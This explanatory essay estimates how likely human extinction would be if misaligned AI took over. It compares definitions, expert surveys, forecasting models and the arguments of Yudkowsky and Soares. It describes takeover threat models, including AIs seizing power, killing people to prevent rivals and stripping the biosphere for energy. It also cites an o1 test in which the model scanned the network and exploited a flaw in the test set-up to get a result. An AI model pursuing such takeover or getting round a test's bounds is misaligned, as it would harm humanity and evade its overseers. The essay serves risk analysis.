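# How likely human extinction would be if misaligned AI took over

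## What the question asks, and what counts as takeover and extinction

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize control of the world from humans. The main worry is misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. Most accounts of the risk also assume superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. People who study the risk argue mainly about how likely a takeover is, but they also disagree widely about whether humans would survive one. Some think a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, while others put the chance of that below 20%.

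Some of that gap reflects real disagreement about how AIs would behave. The rest comes from people using "takeover", "death" and "extinction" to mean different things. It's hard to tell how much of the gap is real disagreement without first defining those terms.

### A conditional question

Imagine 100 futures, all equally likely. Misaligned AI takes over in 20 of them, and in 5 of those 20 every human dies. In the other 80 there is no takeover and humanity carries on. The unconditional chance of extinction is then 5 in 100, or 5%. To get the conditional chance, throw out the 80 futures without a takeover and look only at the 20 that remain: 5 in 20, or 25%. Writing T for takeover, E for extinction and a vertical bar for "given":

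P(E | T) = P(E and T) / P(T) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25

You can infer little about the unconditional chance of extinction from the chance of extinction given takeover, or the reverse. Someone who sees an 80% chance of takeover, and thinks a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone, gets an unconditional chance of 20%. Someone who sees only a 5% chance of takeover, but a 100% chance of extinction if it happens, gets an unconditional chance of 5%. People who give a "P(doom)", an informal term for the chance of an AI catastrophe, usually don't say which of the two chances they mean, and often don't say whether "doom" means death or loss of control.

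When stating the probability of extinction given AI takeover, it is easy to leave out the condition. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated a 25% chance of extinction given takeover, but his closing lines originally omitted "given takeover". A commenter had to go back through the post to check which probability he meant, and Greenblatt added the missing words.

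### Takeover and disempowerment

Greenblatt counts an outcome as takeover only if misaligned AIs end up seizing effectively all the power of the civilisation that began on Earth. The AIs must go egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans may be controlling them, so a general who stages a coup with obedient AI doesn't count. Power that humans sold to the AIs doesn't count either, provided the AIs largely keep their side of the deal. He also excludes futures in which digital post-humans, such as computer emulations of human minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

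These exclusions affect the answer. Greenblatt's definition excludes AIs that honour their bargains with humans, which are presumably more likely than most to leave humans alive. Someone who included them could share all of Greenblatt's beliefs about AI and still estimate a lower chance of extinction.

Disempowerment is broader than takeover and means that humans permanently lose control of their collective future, whether or not they die. If governments and companies handed one decision after another to AI systems, under contracts that the systems honoured, until nobody could take them back, humans would no longer be in charge. This wouldn't be a takeover in Greenblatt's sense, because nobody would have seized anything.

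*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021), one of the best-known analyses of AI risk, also centres on disempowerment. It breaks the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplied together, these come to about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later. The fifth premise is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures still open to civilisation. None of the six is about people dying. Carlsmith mentions extinction as one way AIs might disempower people, but he also thinks they could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. His 5% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies, and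 no such estimate can be derived from it.

"Existential risk" is also broader than extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives the usual definition, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. An irrecoverable collapse or a lasting dystopia would therefore count even if billions of people were still alive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe simply as human extinction and rejects that definition. A forecaster can consider a terrible future very likely without considering extinction very likely.

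### Everyone, most people, or the average

*Human extinction*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines extinction as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*. Many writers use a looser definition. For ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe must eliminate virtually all humans and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman (2025) use "omnicidal" for events that kill all or almost all humans.

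A disaster that killed "almost all" people could still leave many survivors. If 99% of eight billion people died, 80 million would remain, about the population of Germany. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but humanity would have a decent chance of recovering, at least if nothing prevented it.

This is why it helps to keep apart the chance that everyone dies, the chance that most people die (more than half), and expected fatalities, the average share of living people killed, weighted by how likely each outcome is. People slide between these constantly. Here are two invented forecasts of what follows a takeover:

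| Invented forecast | Everyone dies | Most people die | Expected fatalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance that all die, a 50% chance that nobody does | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50% |
| A 60% chance that 80% die, a 40% chance that 5% die | 0% | 60% | 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50% |

Expected fatalities are identical. In the first forecast extinction is a coin flip, and in the second it never happens.

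Expected fatalities limit how likely extinction and the death of most people can be, but don't determine either probability. If extinction happens by killing, its probability can't exceed expected fatalities, because the futures in which everyone dies contribute their whole probability to the average. The chance that most people die must be less than twice expected fatalities, because each of those futures contributes more than half of its probability. Expected fatalities of 50% are therefore compatible with any chance of extinction from zero to 50%. Greenblatt estimates expected fatalities at 50% and the chance of extinction at 25%, the middle of that range. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with little chance of anything in between.

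Which number matters depends on what one is worried about. Expected fatalities, as a share of people now alive, equal the chance that a randomly chosen one of them is killed, so they are the natural figure for anyone thinking about their own prospects or their children's. That figure is almost the same whether 99.9% of people die or all of them do, but many philosophers consider this difference the important one. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Émile Torres, 2025) includes among the field's key concepts the idea that catastrophes that cause extinction differ in kind, not only in degree, from those that don't.

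### Hard cases

Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers who write about the end of humanity don't agree on what they mean by "humanity". Torres warns that different meanings of "human extinction" can lead to conflicting conclusions about which futures are best. We can mostly ignore these differences for ordinary causes of extinction, such as asteroids, but they matter more for a superintelligence, which could do much stranger things to people.

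Suppose an AI kills more than 99.9999% of people and keeps the remaining five thousand in an enclosure, where they have children and grandchildren. Greenblatt's footnotes define extinction as every human in this universe being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, so this case doesn't meet his definition. Critch and Tsimerman would count it as an omnicidal event. ÓhÉigeartaigh's wording could be read either way, because the captives reproduce but presumably couldn't feed themselves without the AI. Levin avoids the problem by giving a single probability that covers both extinction and a tiny fraction of humans living in zoo-like conditions. That is reasonable if one thinks the two are about equally bad, but it means his figure and Greenblatt's measure slightly different things.

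Uploads are harder to classify. An upload is a digital copy of a person's brain that a computer can store or run, and an AI with no interest in keeping bodies alive might still scan people before they die. Philosophers have not settled whether such a copy would be the same person as the original. Greenblatt avoids the question by using a test of consent. An upload doesn't count as death if the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection, but it does if they would still object after thinking it over, including because of what happens to them once they are running.

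If an AI scanned everybody by force, some people would come to accept their new existence and others, perhaps on religious grounds, never would. Oddly, the test would then count the same act as survival for the first group and death for the second. Since extinction requires every human to be dead, one person who accepted being an upload would be enough to prevent it, even if no living human body remained.

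One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought this too generous, arguing that most people, by their current beliefs, would consider an involuntary upload closer to death than to survival. The commenter also asked about an AI that leaves people only three options: die, live on at some modest standard, or accept uploading and live a thousand times better. Most might choose uploading, but it's doubtful that this would be meaningful consent. Greenblatt agreed that the issue was messy but didn't think it changed his estimates much, because keeping people physically alive would take an AI only slightly more resources than uploading them, and an AI that cared about their preferences would have reason to do so. Elsewhere in the comments, though, he wrote that the details of what counts as extinction "might matter a bunch".

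The original footnotes don't cover an AI that stores the scans and never runs them, but Greenblatt agreed in the comments that an upload which stays paused forever is a dead person. He added that running a few uploads would take so few resources on a cosmic scale that he'd expect it to happen if the AI had any motive for it at all. This leaves a gap around his time limit, because he doesn't say whether humanity would have been extinct in the meantime if the scans sat in storage for 400 years and were then run. He does set aside cases where an AI later simulates or creates human-like beings that don't really descend from anyone now living, so making new humans from scratch wouldn't undo an extinction. It's less clear whether growing them from stored DNA would.

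An AI could make everyone infertile but otherwise leave them alone, and the last person would die of old age a little over a century later. Torres's distinction between going extinct and being extinct fits this case well, since the process would be gentle but the result would be the same as after a massacre. Greenblatt never mentions sterilisation, but his definition covers it because everyone would be dead within 300 years as a result of the takeover. His definition would not cover a decline that took four centuries because the AI held the birth rate slightly too low. He also doesn't count it as extinction when humans make an informed decision to die out. Critch and Tsimerman's definition refers to humans being killed, so read literally it doesn't cover the sterilised population.

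The arithmetic above also fails in this case. The chance of extinction is 100%, but expected fatalities are close to zero, because on the natural way of counting nobody has been killed. Using expected fatalities as a ceiling on the chance of extinction assumes that the AI doesn't take this route.

In the last case, an AI leaves people's bodies intact but alters their brains so that they approve of it wholeheartedly. They eat, talk, raise families and report being very happy. Under the wiki's definition this is not extinction, but Greenblatt counts it as death, and gives almost exactly this example. He includes any modification without informed consent that the person would have considered about as bad as dying, or that turns them into an extremely different person. Extinction as he defines it could therefore happen with eight billion people still walking around. He calls such outcomes unlikely,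 so they probably contribute little to his 25%. He doesn't say how much change counts as death, though, and an AI could change people a great deal through persuasion alone. It is also unclear whether his definition covers children born after the takeover whom the AI raises to adore it, since they had no earlier selves for it to alter.

### How a takeover could kill people, and what could stop it

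Greenblatt groups the possible causes of death into three categories. AIs might kill people to gain or keep power, because surviving humans can fight back. Industrial expansion, in which AIs very rapidly build factories, power plants and spacecraft, could make Earth unlivable as a by-product, for example by boiling the oceans. Or AIs might actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, possibly because humans featured so prominently in their training.

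Only the last of these involves anything like malice. Carlsmith points out that an AI in conflict with people might harm them without hating them, if they threaten its plans or compete with it for resources. Industrial expansion could kill people through indifference alone. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that changes the planet's environment on a large scale and drives humans extinct because their survival doesn't matter to it.

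But an AI might have a motive to spare humans, meaning any reason, however weak, to give something up to keep them alive. It might care about people a little for their own sake, or expect another powerful party, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for doing so. Greenblatt thinks that if AIs held all the power and had no such motive, every human would die, most probably through industrial expansion. He also thinks that a very weak motive could be enough to save people from that expansion, because sheltering them would use up so little of what the AI stands to gain. A weak motive would do much less to restrain an AI that needed people dead to win, or one that wanted them dead.

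## Public warnings and surveys that merge extinction with loss of control

The most widely quoted figures on AI risk don't give the chance that a takeover would kill everyone. A few are estimates of the overall chance that AI will kill everyone, with no separate figure for takeover. Many more combine extinction with permanent loss of control, so a future where everyone dies and a future where eight billion people live on under AI rule count as the same outcome.

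### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported replies from two researchers still at the company. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years.

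Of these statements, only Hubinger's includes a number. Coxon and Marks were describing what other people think could happen. Marks's bracketed wording is also broad, since permanent AI rule over a living but powerless humanity might well be "similarly bad".

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but he was talking about losing control, not extinction as the headline suggests. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives two much higher figures, one from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

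| Researcher | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | Possibly within a few years | None given |
| Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Very near term | "Meaningful risk" |
| Irving | Human extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
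| Williams | Human extinction | Within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

None of these is the chance of extinction given takeover. Williams does attach a condition, but it concerns what governments and companies do beforehand.

Hubinger's figure sets a floor, if we assume that all the deaths he has in mind would follow a takeover. The chance of takeover can't be above 100%, so the chance of extinction given takeover would have to be more than 10%. It would have to be more than 50% if he thought a takeover within the decade was 20% likely, and more than 12.5% if he thought it was 80% likely. He didn't give a figure for takeover in that post, so we can't infer more than the 10% floor.

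Even this lower bound is somewhat uncertain, because AI could also kill everyone without taking over, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. However, Hubinger went on to say that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that misaligned AI was his main concern. His ten-year limit would also exclude a case in which an AI seized power in 2035 and made Earth unlivable in 2040, while the 300 years that Greenblatt allows would include it.

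People tend to drop distinctions like these when they repeat others' claims. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted Marks without the words in brackets, so his statement appeared to be about extinction alone. She also noted that Hubinger's figure was close to the 10% that machine learning researchers gave in a 2022 survey. But the researchers were estimating the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, with no time limit, while Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone is dead within ten years. Someone who shared his view should therefore give a higher, perhaps much higher, answer to the survey's question.

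Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, warned readers that "doom" has no agreed meaning, but then listed P(doom) figures from Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and others without sorting them by meaning. He also included a chart in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%. The data came from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts. In that study, a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a large enough stock market crash would count even if nobody died.

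### Surveys of AI safety leaders and AI researchers

Even a survey of people who work on these risks full time combined extinction and loss of control in one question. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

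The question doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would count. It also doesn't require a takeover, so a lawful but permanent handover to AI systems would count.

Some respondents explained their answers, and they clearly had very different futures in mind. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought extinction quite likely if people lost control. A third thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about, and got most of their probability from the knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One said the term wouldn't apply if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans of today's kind were around.

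The respondents were also a select group. Most people at such a meeting already think the risks are worth devoting their careers to, and one critic complained that the invitations favoured a particular circle within the field. That is a good reason not to treat 25% as the view of AI experts in general. Even with a representative sample, the figure would still have combined extinction with disempowerment.

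The best-known survey of AI researchers has the same problem. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, first ran it in 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each person received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause and the time limit:

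| Cause | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row is the closest to takeover, but it still gives the chance that people lose control *and* suffer one of the two outcomes. To work out the chance of extinction if people lose control, we would also need to know how likely the respondents thought a loss of control was and how they divided the outcomes between extinction and disempowerment.

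The second row is also odd because its median is twice the first row's. Losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could bring about these outcomes, so its probability should be no higher than the one in the first row. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affects the answers. Perhaps respondents found the outcome easier to imagine when the question mentioned a specific cause. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022.

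Everyone in the 2023 survey also divided 100% among possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was 5% and the mean 9%. Grace and colleagues suggested that most of this probability might be for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, because the answers resembled those to the more specific questions, but we still can't tell how much was for extinction alone. Their section on the specific questions is headed "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", although those questions also covered disempowerment.

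Critics have mostly objected to other features of the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the question was framed, and others have suspected that worried researchers were more willing to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the second complaint fairly well in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. Grace also ran a round of the survey in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when she wrote the FAQ.

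Other surveys have adopted the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first question for the audience of a talk at Harvard University and found a mean of 50.5% before the event, about three times the figure for AI researchers. The paper attributes this partly to who chose to attend. The result doesn't show that half the audience, or anyone in it, expected to be killed.

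A single number for extinction and loss of control combined is useful for judging existential risk, which can cover both, but it's not much use for finding out whether people would survive.

### What a merged figure leaves open

Suppose that three people all say there is a 25% chance of "extinction or disempowerment". To keep things simple, suppose also that they think AI is the only possible cause and that nobody dies out without a takeover. They could still have completely different views about what a takeover would do:

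| Invented forecaster | Takeover, everyone dies | Takeover, people survive | Peaceful handover, people survive | Merged answer | Extinction given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 24% | 0% | 25% | 1/25 = 4% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 10/20 = 50% |
| C | 5% | 0% | 20% | 25% | 5/5 = 100% |

If A moved the last percentage point from the first column to the second, the conditional chance of extinction would fall to zero. A merged answer of 25% is therefore compatible with any conditional chance from 0 to 100%, and so is an answer of 5% or 70%. When someone raises their merged answer, we can infer that they are more worried, but not whether they are more worried about extinction.

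C thinks that any AI that seized power would kill everyone, but that most AIs will never need to seize it because people will hand it over. Only a fifth of C's bad futures therefore involve extinction. Even a survey that split the 25% into 5% extinction and 20% disempowerment would give the wrong impression that C is fairly relaxed about human survival. Forecasting tournaments that ask about extinction separately improve on a merged question, but without a matching figure for takeover they can't settle how likely extinction would be if misaligned AI took over.

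*quick polls on agi doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, was a small attempt to separate the outcomes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is roughly as capable as people in every area. One poll was about the probability of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, given AGI, and another was about "disempowerment without mass loss of life given AGI". The median was 15% for both. If we treat these as one person's views and assume that every catastrophe comes with a takeover, then mass death follows 15/(15 + 15), or half, of all takeovers.

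I wouldn't treat that as a finding, because the catastrophe poll had 12 votes and the disempowerment poll had between five and seven.

Medians from different groups of voters also don't combine like this in general. And "mass loss of life" is much broader than extinction, since the accompanying list of scenarios included a catastrophe that kills 10% of people.

The definitions and comments are more informative than the medians. In a separate poll with 21 votes, people picked the mildest scenario they would still call doom, from a list that ran from a suffering catastrophe to greater inequality in a richer world. About 80% did not count disempowerment as doom, so their P(doom) and the 25% from the summit measure different things. One voter put disempowerment without mass death at 60% and considered catastrophe much less likely, which implies that most takeovers would spare most people. Another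 commenter thought the scenarios in between were unstable, because people who are powerless and in the way end up dead. Both could have given the same probability if asked a single question that covered extinction and loss of control together.

### Models that settle the question by assumption

Forecasts that are broken into steps often leave out the chance of surviving a takeover, though breaking them up should help by giving each belief its own number.

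Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities. The first, p1, is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than humans arrives within some period. Given that, p2 is the chance that AI takes over the main decisions, p3 is the chance that its goals then conflict with human flourishing, and p4 is the chance that an AI with good goals at the start fails to correct them when circumstances change. The two economists combine them as follows:

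p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

With all four probabilities at 50%, the first part is 12.5% and the second 6.25%, so the total is about 19%. The calculation has no fifth probability for what happens to people once a misaligned AI is in charge, so it counts every such case as doom.

Growiec and Prettner define doom as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but elsewhere they describe both parts of the formula as paths to extinction. In their simplest case, an AI that doesn't care about humans devotes the whole economy to something else, such as paperclips. It gives people none of the food and energy they need, so their chance of survival drops to zero from the moment of takeover. In other cases death comes later, for instance when the AI discovers how to stop producing something that humans need but its goals leave out.

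This follows if the AI gives human survival no weight. If it gave survival even a little weight, it might do best by leaving people enough to live on, and the model leaves out that possibility. If someone accepts 50% for each of the four steps but shares Greenblatt's view that extinction follows a takeover a quarter of the time, applying that to both paths cuts 19% to just under 5%. Extinction isn't certain in Growiec and Prettner's own last case either. They say that if the AI stops working and leaves people to rebuild, this may or may not threaten humanity's existence.

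Their main result is that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to build such AI if some risk remained. If extra consumption can raise welfare without limit, however, enormous growth may be worth the risk. The calculation sets welfare to zero at death. If people survived a takeover and lived tolerably well, they would lose less, and the planner would pay less to prevent it.

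In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Failing that, the AI's goals might not lead it to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so they multiply the chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier safeguards have failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the risk of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. They consider the most optimistic numbers unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

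By destruction, Cappelen and colleagues mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. If AIs hold political control but people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, they count that as survival. Growiec and Prettner would presumably call it permanent disempowerment, and therefore doom. Cappelen and colleagues also look a few thousand years ahead, much further than the summit's horizon of 2100.

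Cappelen and colleagues include the chance of surviving a takeover in their model's third safeguard. They count AI goals as safe enough if they don't lead to humanity's destruction, even if the AI seizes Earth and leaves people to live in something like a wildlife refuge. A 50% chance that this safeguard fails could therefore mean that half of all extremely powerful AIs would try to take over and all of those would destroy humanity. It could also mean that all of them would try and half would let people live. Both interpretations give a 6.25% chance that humanity is destroyed, but a successful takeover always destroys humanity in the first and does so half the time in the second.

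## Yudkowsky and Soares: almost every takeover kills everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a misaligned superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone once it had the power to. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop frontier AI development worldwide. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the view widely known, and its website answers a long list of objections. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, had already set out the core of the argument, and Yudkowsky defended one part of it in a 2024 essay about sunlight. It goes roughly like this:

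1. A superintelligence that companies build with today's methods would end up with aims that give humans no weight.
2. An AI with such aims would use the biosphere and the Sun's energy for its own purposes, and people would die as a result.
3. It would also have a reason to kill people deliberately, because people who built one superintelligence could build a rival.
4. Making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

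What an indifferent AI would do is a separate matter from whether AIs would be indifferent. Most of the disagreement is about the latter.

### Energy and sunlight

Soares argues that an AI would have a reason to kill people and other living things, because they contain a lot of energy, which is why animals eat them. He says an AI that burned them could do everything else it wanted a little sooner. This is his reply to the many people who hope that an AI would leave them alone because it had no particular reason to kill them. He estimates, from memory and without rechecking, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day.

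On that figure, burning the whole biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Sun puts out that much in less than a hundredth of a second, but Soares points out that an AI able to harvest the Sun could use both. If it gives the biosphere no weight, it will burn it whenever that yields more energy than it takes. The AI would also have a reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, and launching its probes slightly earlier would let it reach more of them.

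People could also die without the AI touching anything on Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of energy collectors, Earth would freeze. The AI could leave a gap in the shell, and Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, works out what that would cost. Earth's radius r is about 6.4 million metres and its distance d from the Sun about 150 billion metres, so the share of sunlight it intercepts is

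πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is one part in about 2.2 billion. Optimists conclude that a superintelligence would hardly miss it. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it and would still say no. His whole fortune would cover only about two billion gifts of $77, and there are far more possible uses for $77 than that.

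Yudkowsky's aim in the essay is narrower than the title suggests: he wants to refute only the claim that the size of the solar system will protect us. He notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth (growing their food takes much more). An AI that wanted people alive could therefore keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system. He thinks nobody can make an AI want this with today's methods, but calls that "a different and longer argument".

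Some readers of Soares's post doubted that anyone could build a Dyson sphere. One asked where the material would come from. Another estimated that Mercury, Venus and Mars could supply a metre-thick shell with ten times the Sun's surface area. That estimate is too low, because the three planets have enough volume for a shell with almost 200 times the Sun's surface area. There is therefore enough material, although nobody knows how to do the engineering. The argument also doesn't depend on a Dyson sphere. Paul Christiano, whose estimate is much lower than Soares's, thinks industrial expansion is a more plausible danger to people.

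### Would an AI want all of it?

An AI that was content with a few gigawatts would not block Earth's sunlight, and Yudkowsky accepts that his argument requires at least one AI to want far more. His simple answer is that companies would not settle for an AI that wanted so little. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider the project a failure and make another. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, and training an AI on harder and harder problems rewards persistence.

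He illustrates this with a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model was supposed to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, but the program had failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found a second flaw in the test's set-up, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky also mentions Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn even though it has no emotions. A version that let its opponent take a pawn or two would be more complicated to build.

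His more technical answer is that an AI that only wanted "enough" of something might still build a successor that wanted as much as possible, since that is one way to make sure it gets enough. He adds that if training leaves an AI with a hundred desires, only one of them has to be unlimited for extra energy to always be worth having.

o1's behaviour is decent evidence that training produces persistence, but finding a way round a broken test is a long way from wanting the Sun. The argument about companies is also weaker once a takeover has happened, because an undemanding AI that ruled the world could stop OpenAI from building a greedier one. On the other hand, AIs that sit quietly in the woods don't take over. The ones that do are presumably more ambitious than average, which helps Yudkowsky on the conditional question.

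### Why trade wouldn't protect people

Another hope is that humans could pay for their sunlight. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

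| | Freedonia's work | Sylvania's work |
|---|---|---|
| No trade: each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns | 18 + 8 = 26 hours | 30 + 20 = 50 hours |
| Trade: Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 9 + 16 = 25 hours | 45 hours |

The calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. It leaves out the option of taking the Sylvanians' land instead of trading with them, and Yudkowsky notes that Europeans often found Native Americans' land more profitable than trade with them. Soares similarly argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart as soon as it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

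Yudkowsky and Soares often use horses as an example. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the book's website, they write that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. An 80% fall in the human population would be the worst thing ever to happen to humans, but it would leave more than a billion people alive, so the example, taken literally, is one of mass death without extinction. They reply that some horses survived because they were still useful, and the rest because some people happened to love them. They add that better artificial horses would have made the fall steeper.

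They don't think people could stay useful to an AI. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page on the site, points out that a human and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone. They also don't expect an AI's curiosity to save us. According to *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an AI that valued fascination could probably find something more fascinating than humans.

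An AI with no concern for people might still spare them for other reasons. Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, suggested in the comments on Soares's post that people might have some value for science or trade, or that the AI might be unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. Greenblatt would count any of these as a motive to spare people. The claim that an indifferent AI kills everyone therefore holds only if the AI has no such reason, and Soares himself considers it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the records to aliens.

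### Killing people to prevent a rival

In the arguments about energy, human deaths are a side effect, but Soares also gives a reason for an AI to kill people on purpose. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. The AI could try to watch everyone, or secure all its infrastructure against whatever people built next. Soares thinks it would be much easier to disassemble people, especially since they would try their best to evade the surveillance.

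Shulman answered that guarding people would take very few resources. Several superintelligent AI police for each human wouldn't need much energy compared with the human's own body, and they would use the same robots and software that the AI already had everywhere else. If he is far too optimistic, and guarding a person takes 100 times as much energy as keeping them alive, it would take 10 kilowatts per person, or 80 trillion watts for eight billion people. That is about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output, but about four times as much power as the world uses today.

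So the burden of guarding would depend heavily on timing. An AI that still relied on Earth's power stations might not have enough resources for guards on that scale, while an AI that had harvested the Sun could supply them easily. The threat would also shrink over time. One commenter argued that a mature superintelligence would have little to fear from anything humans could build, because it could build much better successors itself. The argument about rivals is therefore a good reason to expect killing during a takeover or soon after it, but a poor reason to expect it a century later.

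Another commenter suggested that the AI could simply destroy human technology, since eight billion people without technology wouldn't build a superintelligence for a very long time. Most people depend on global supply chains and might well starve. Some would presumably survive, so this too would be mass death but not necessarily extinction.

Shulman's point matters a great deal if the AI has a weak motive to spare people, but not much if it gives them no weight at all, because then it has no reason to make even a tiny sacrifice for them.

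### How much depends on indifference

One can accept almost everything Soares and Yudkowsky claim about indifferent AIs and still think that people would probably survive. Write I for "the AI has no motive to spare anyone", and T and E for takeover and extinction as before. Then

P(E | T) = P(I | T) × P(E | I, T) + P(not I | T) × P(E | not I, T)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI with no motive to spare people kills everyone 99% of the time, and that an AI with some motive to spare them still does so 20% of the time, perhaps because it needs to win a war.

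| Chance of no motive to spare | Extinction given takeover |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 95% |
| 50% | 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.20 ≈ 60% |
| 10% | 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.20 ≈ 28% |

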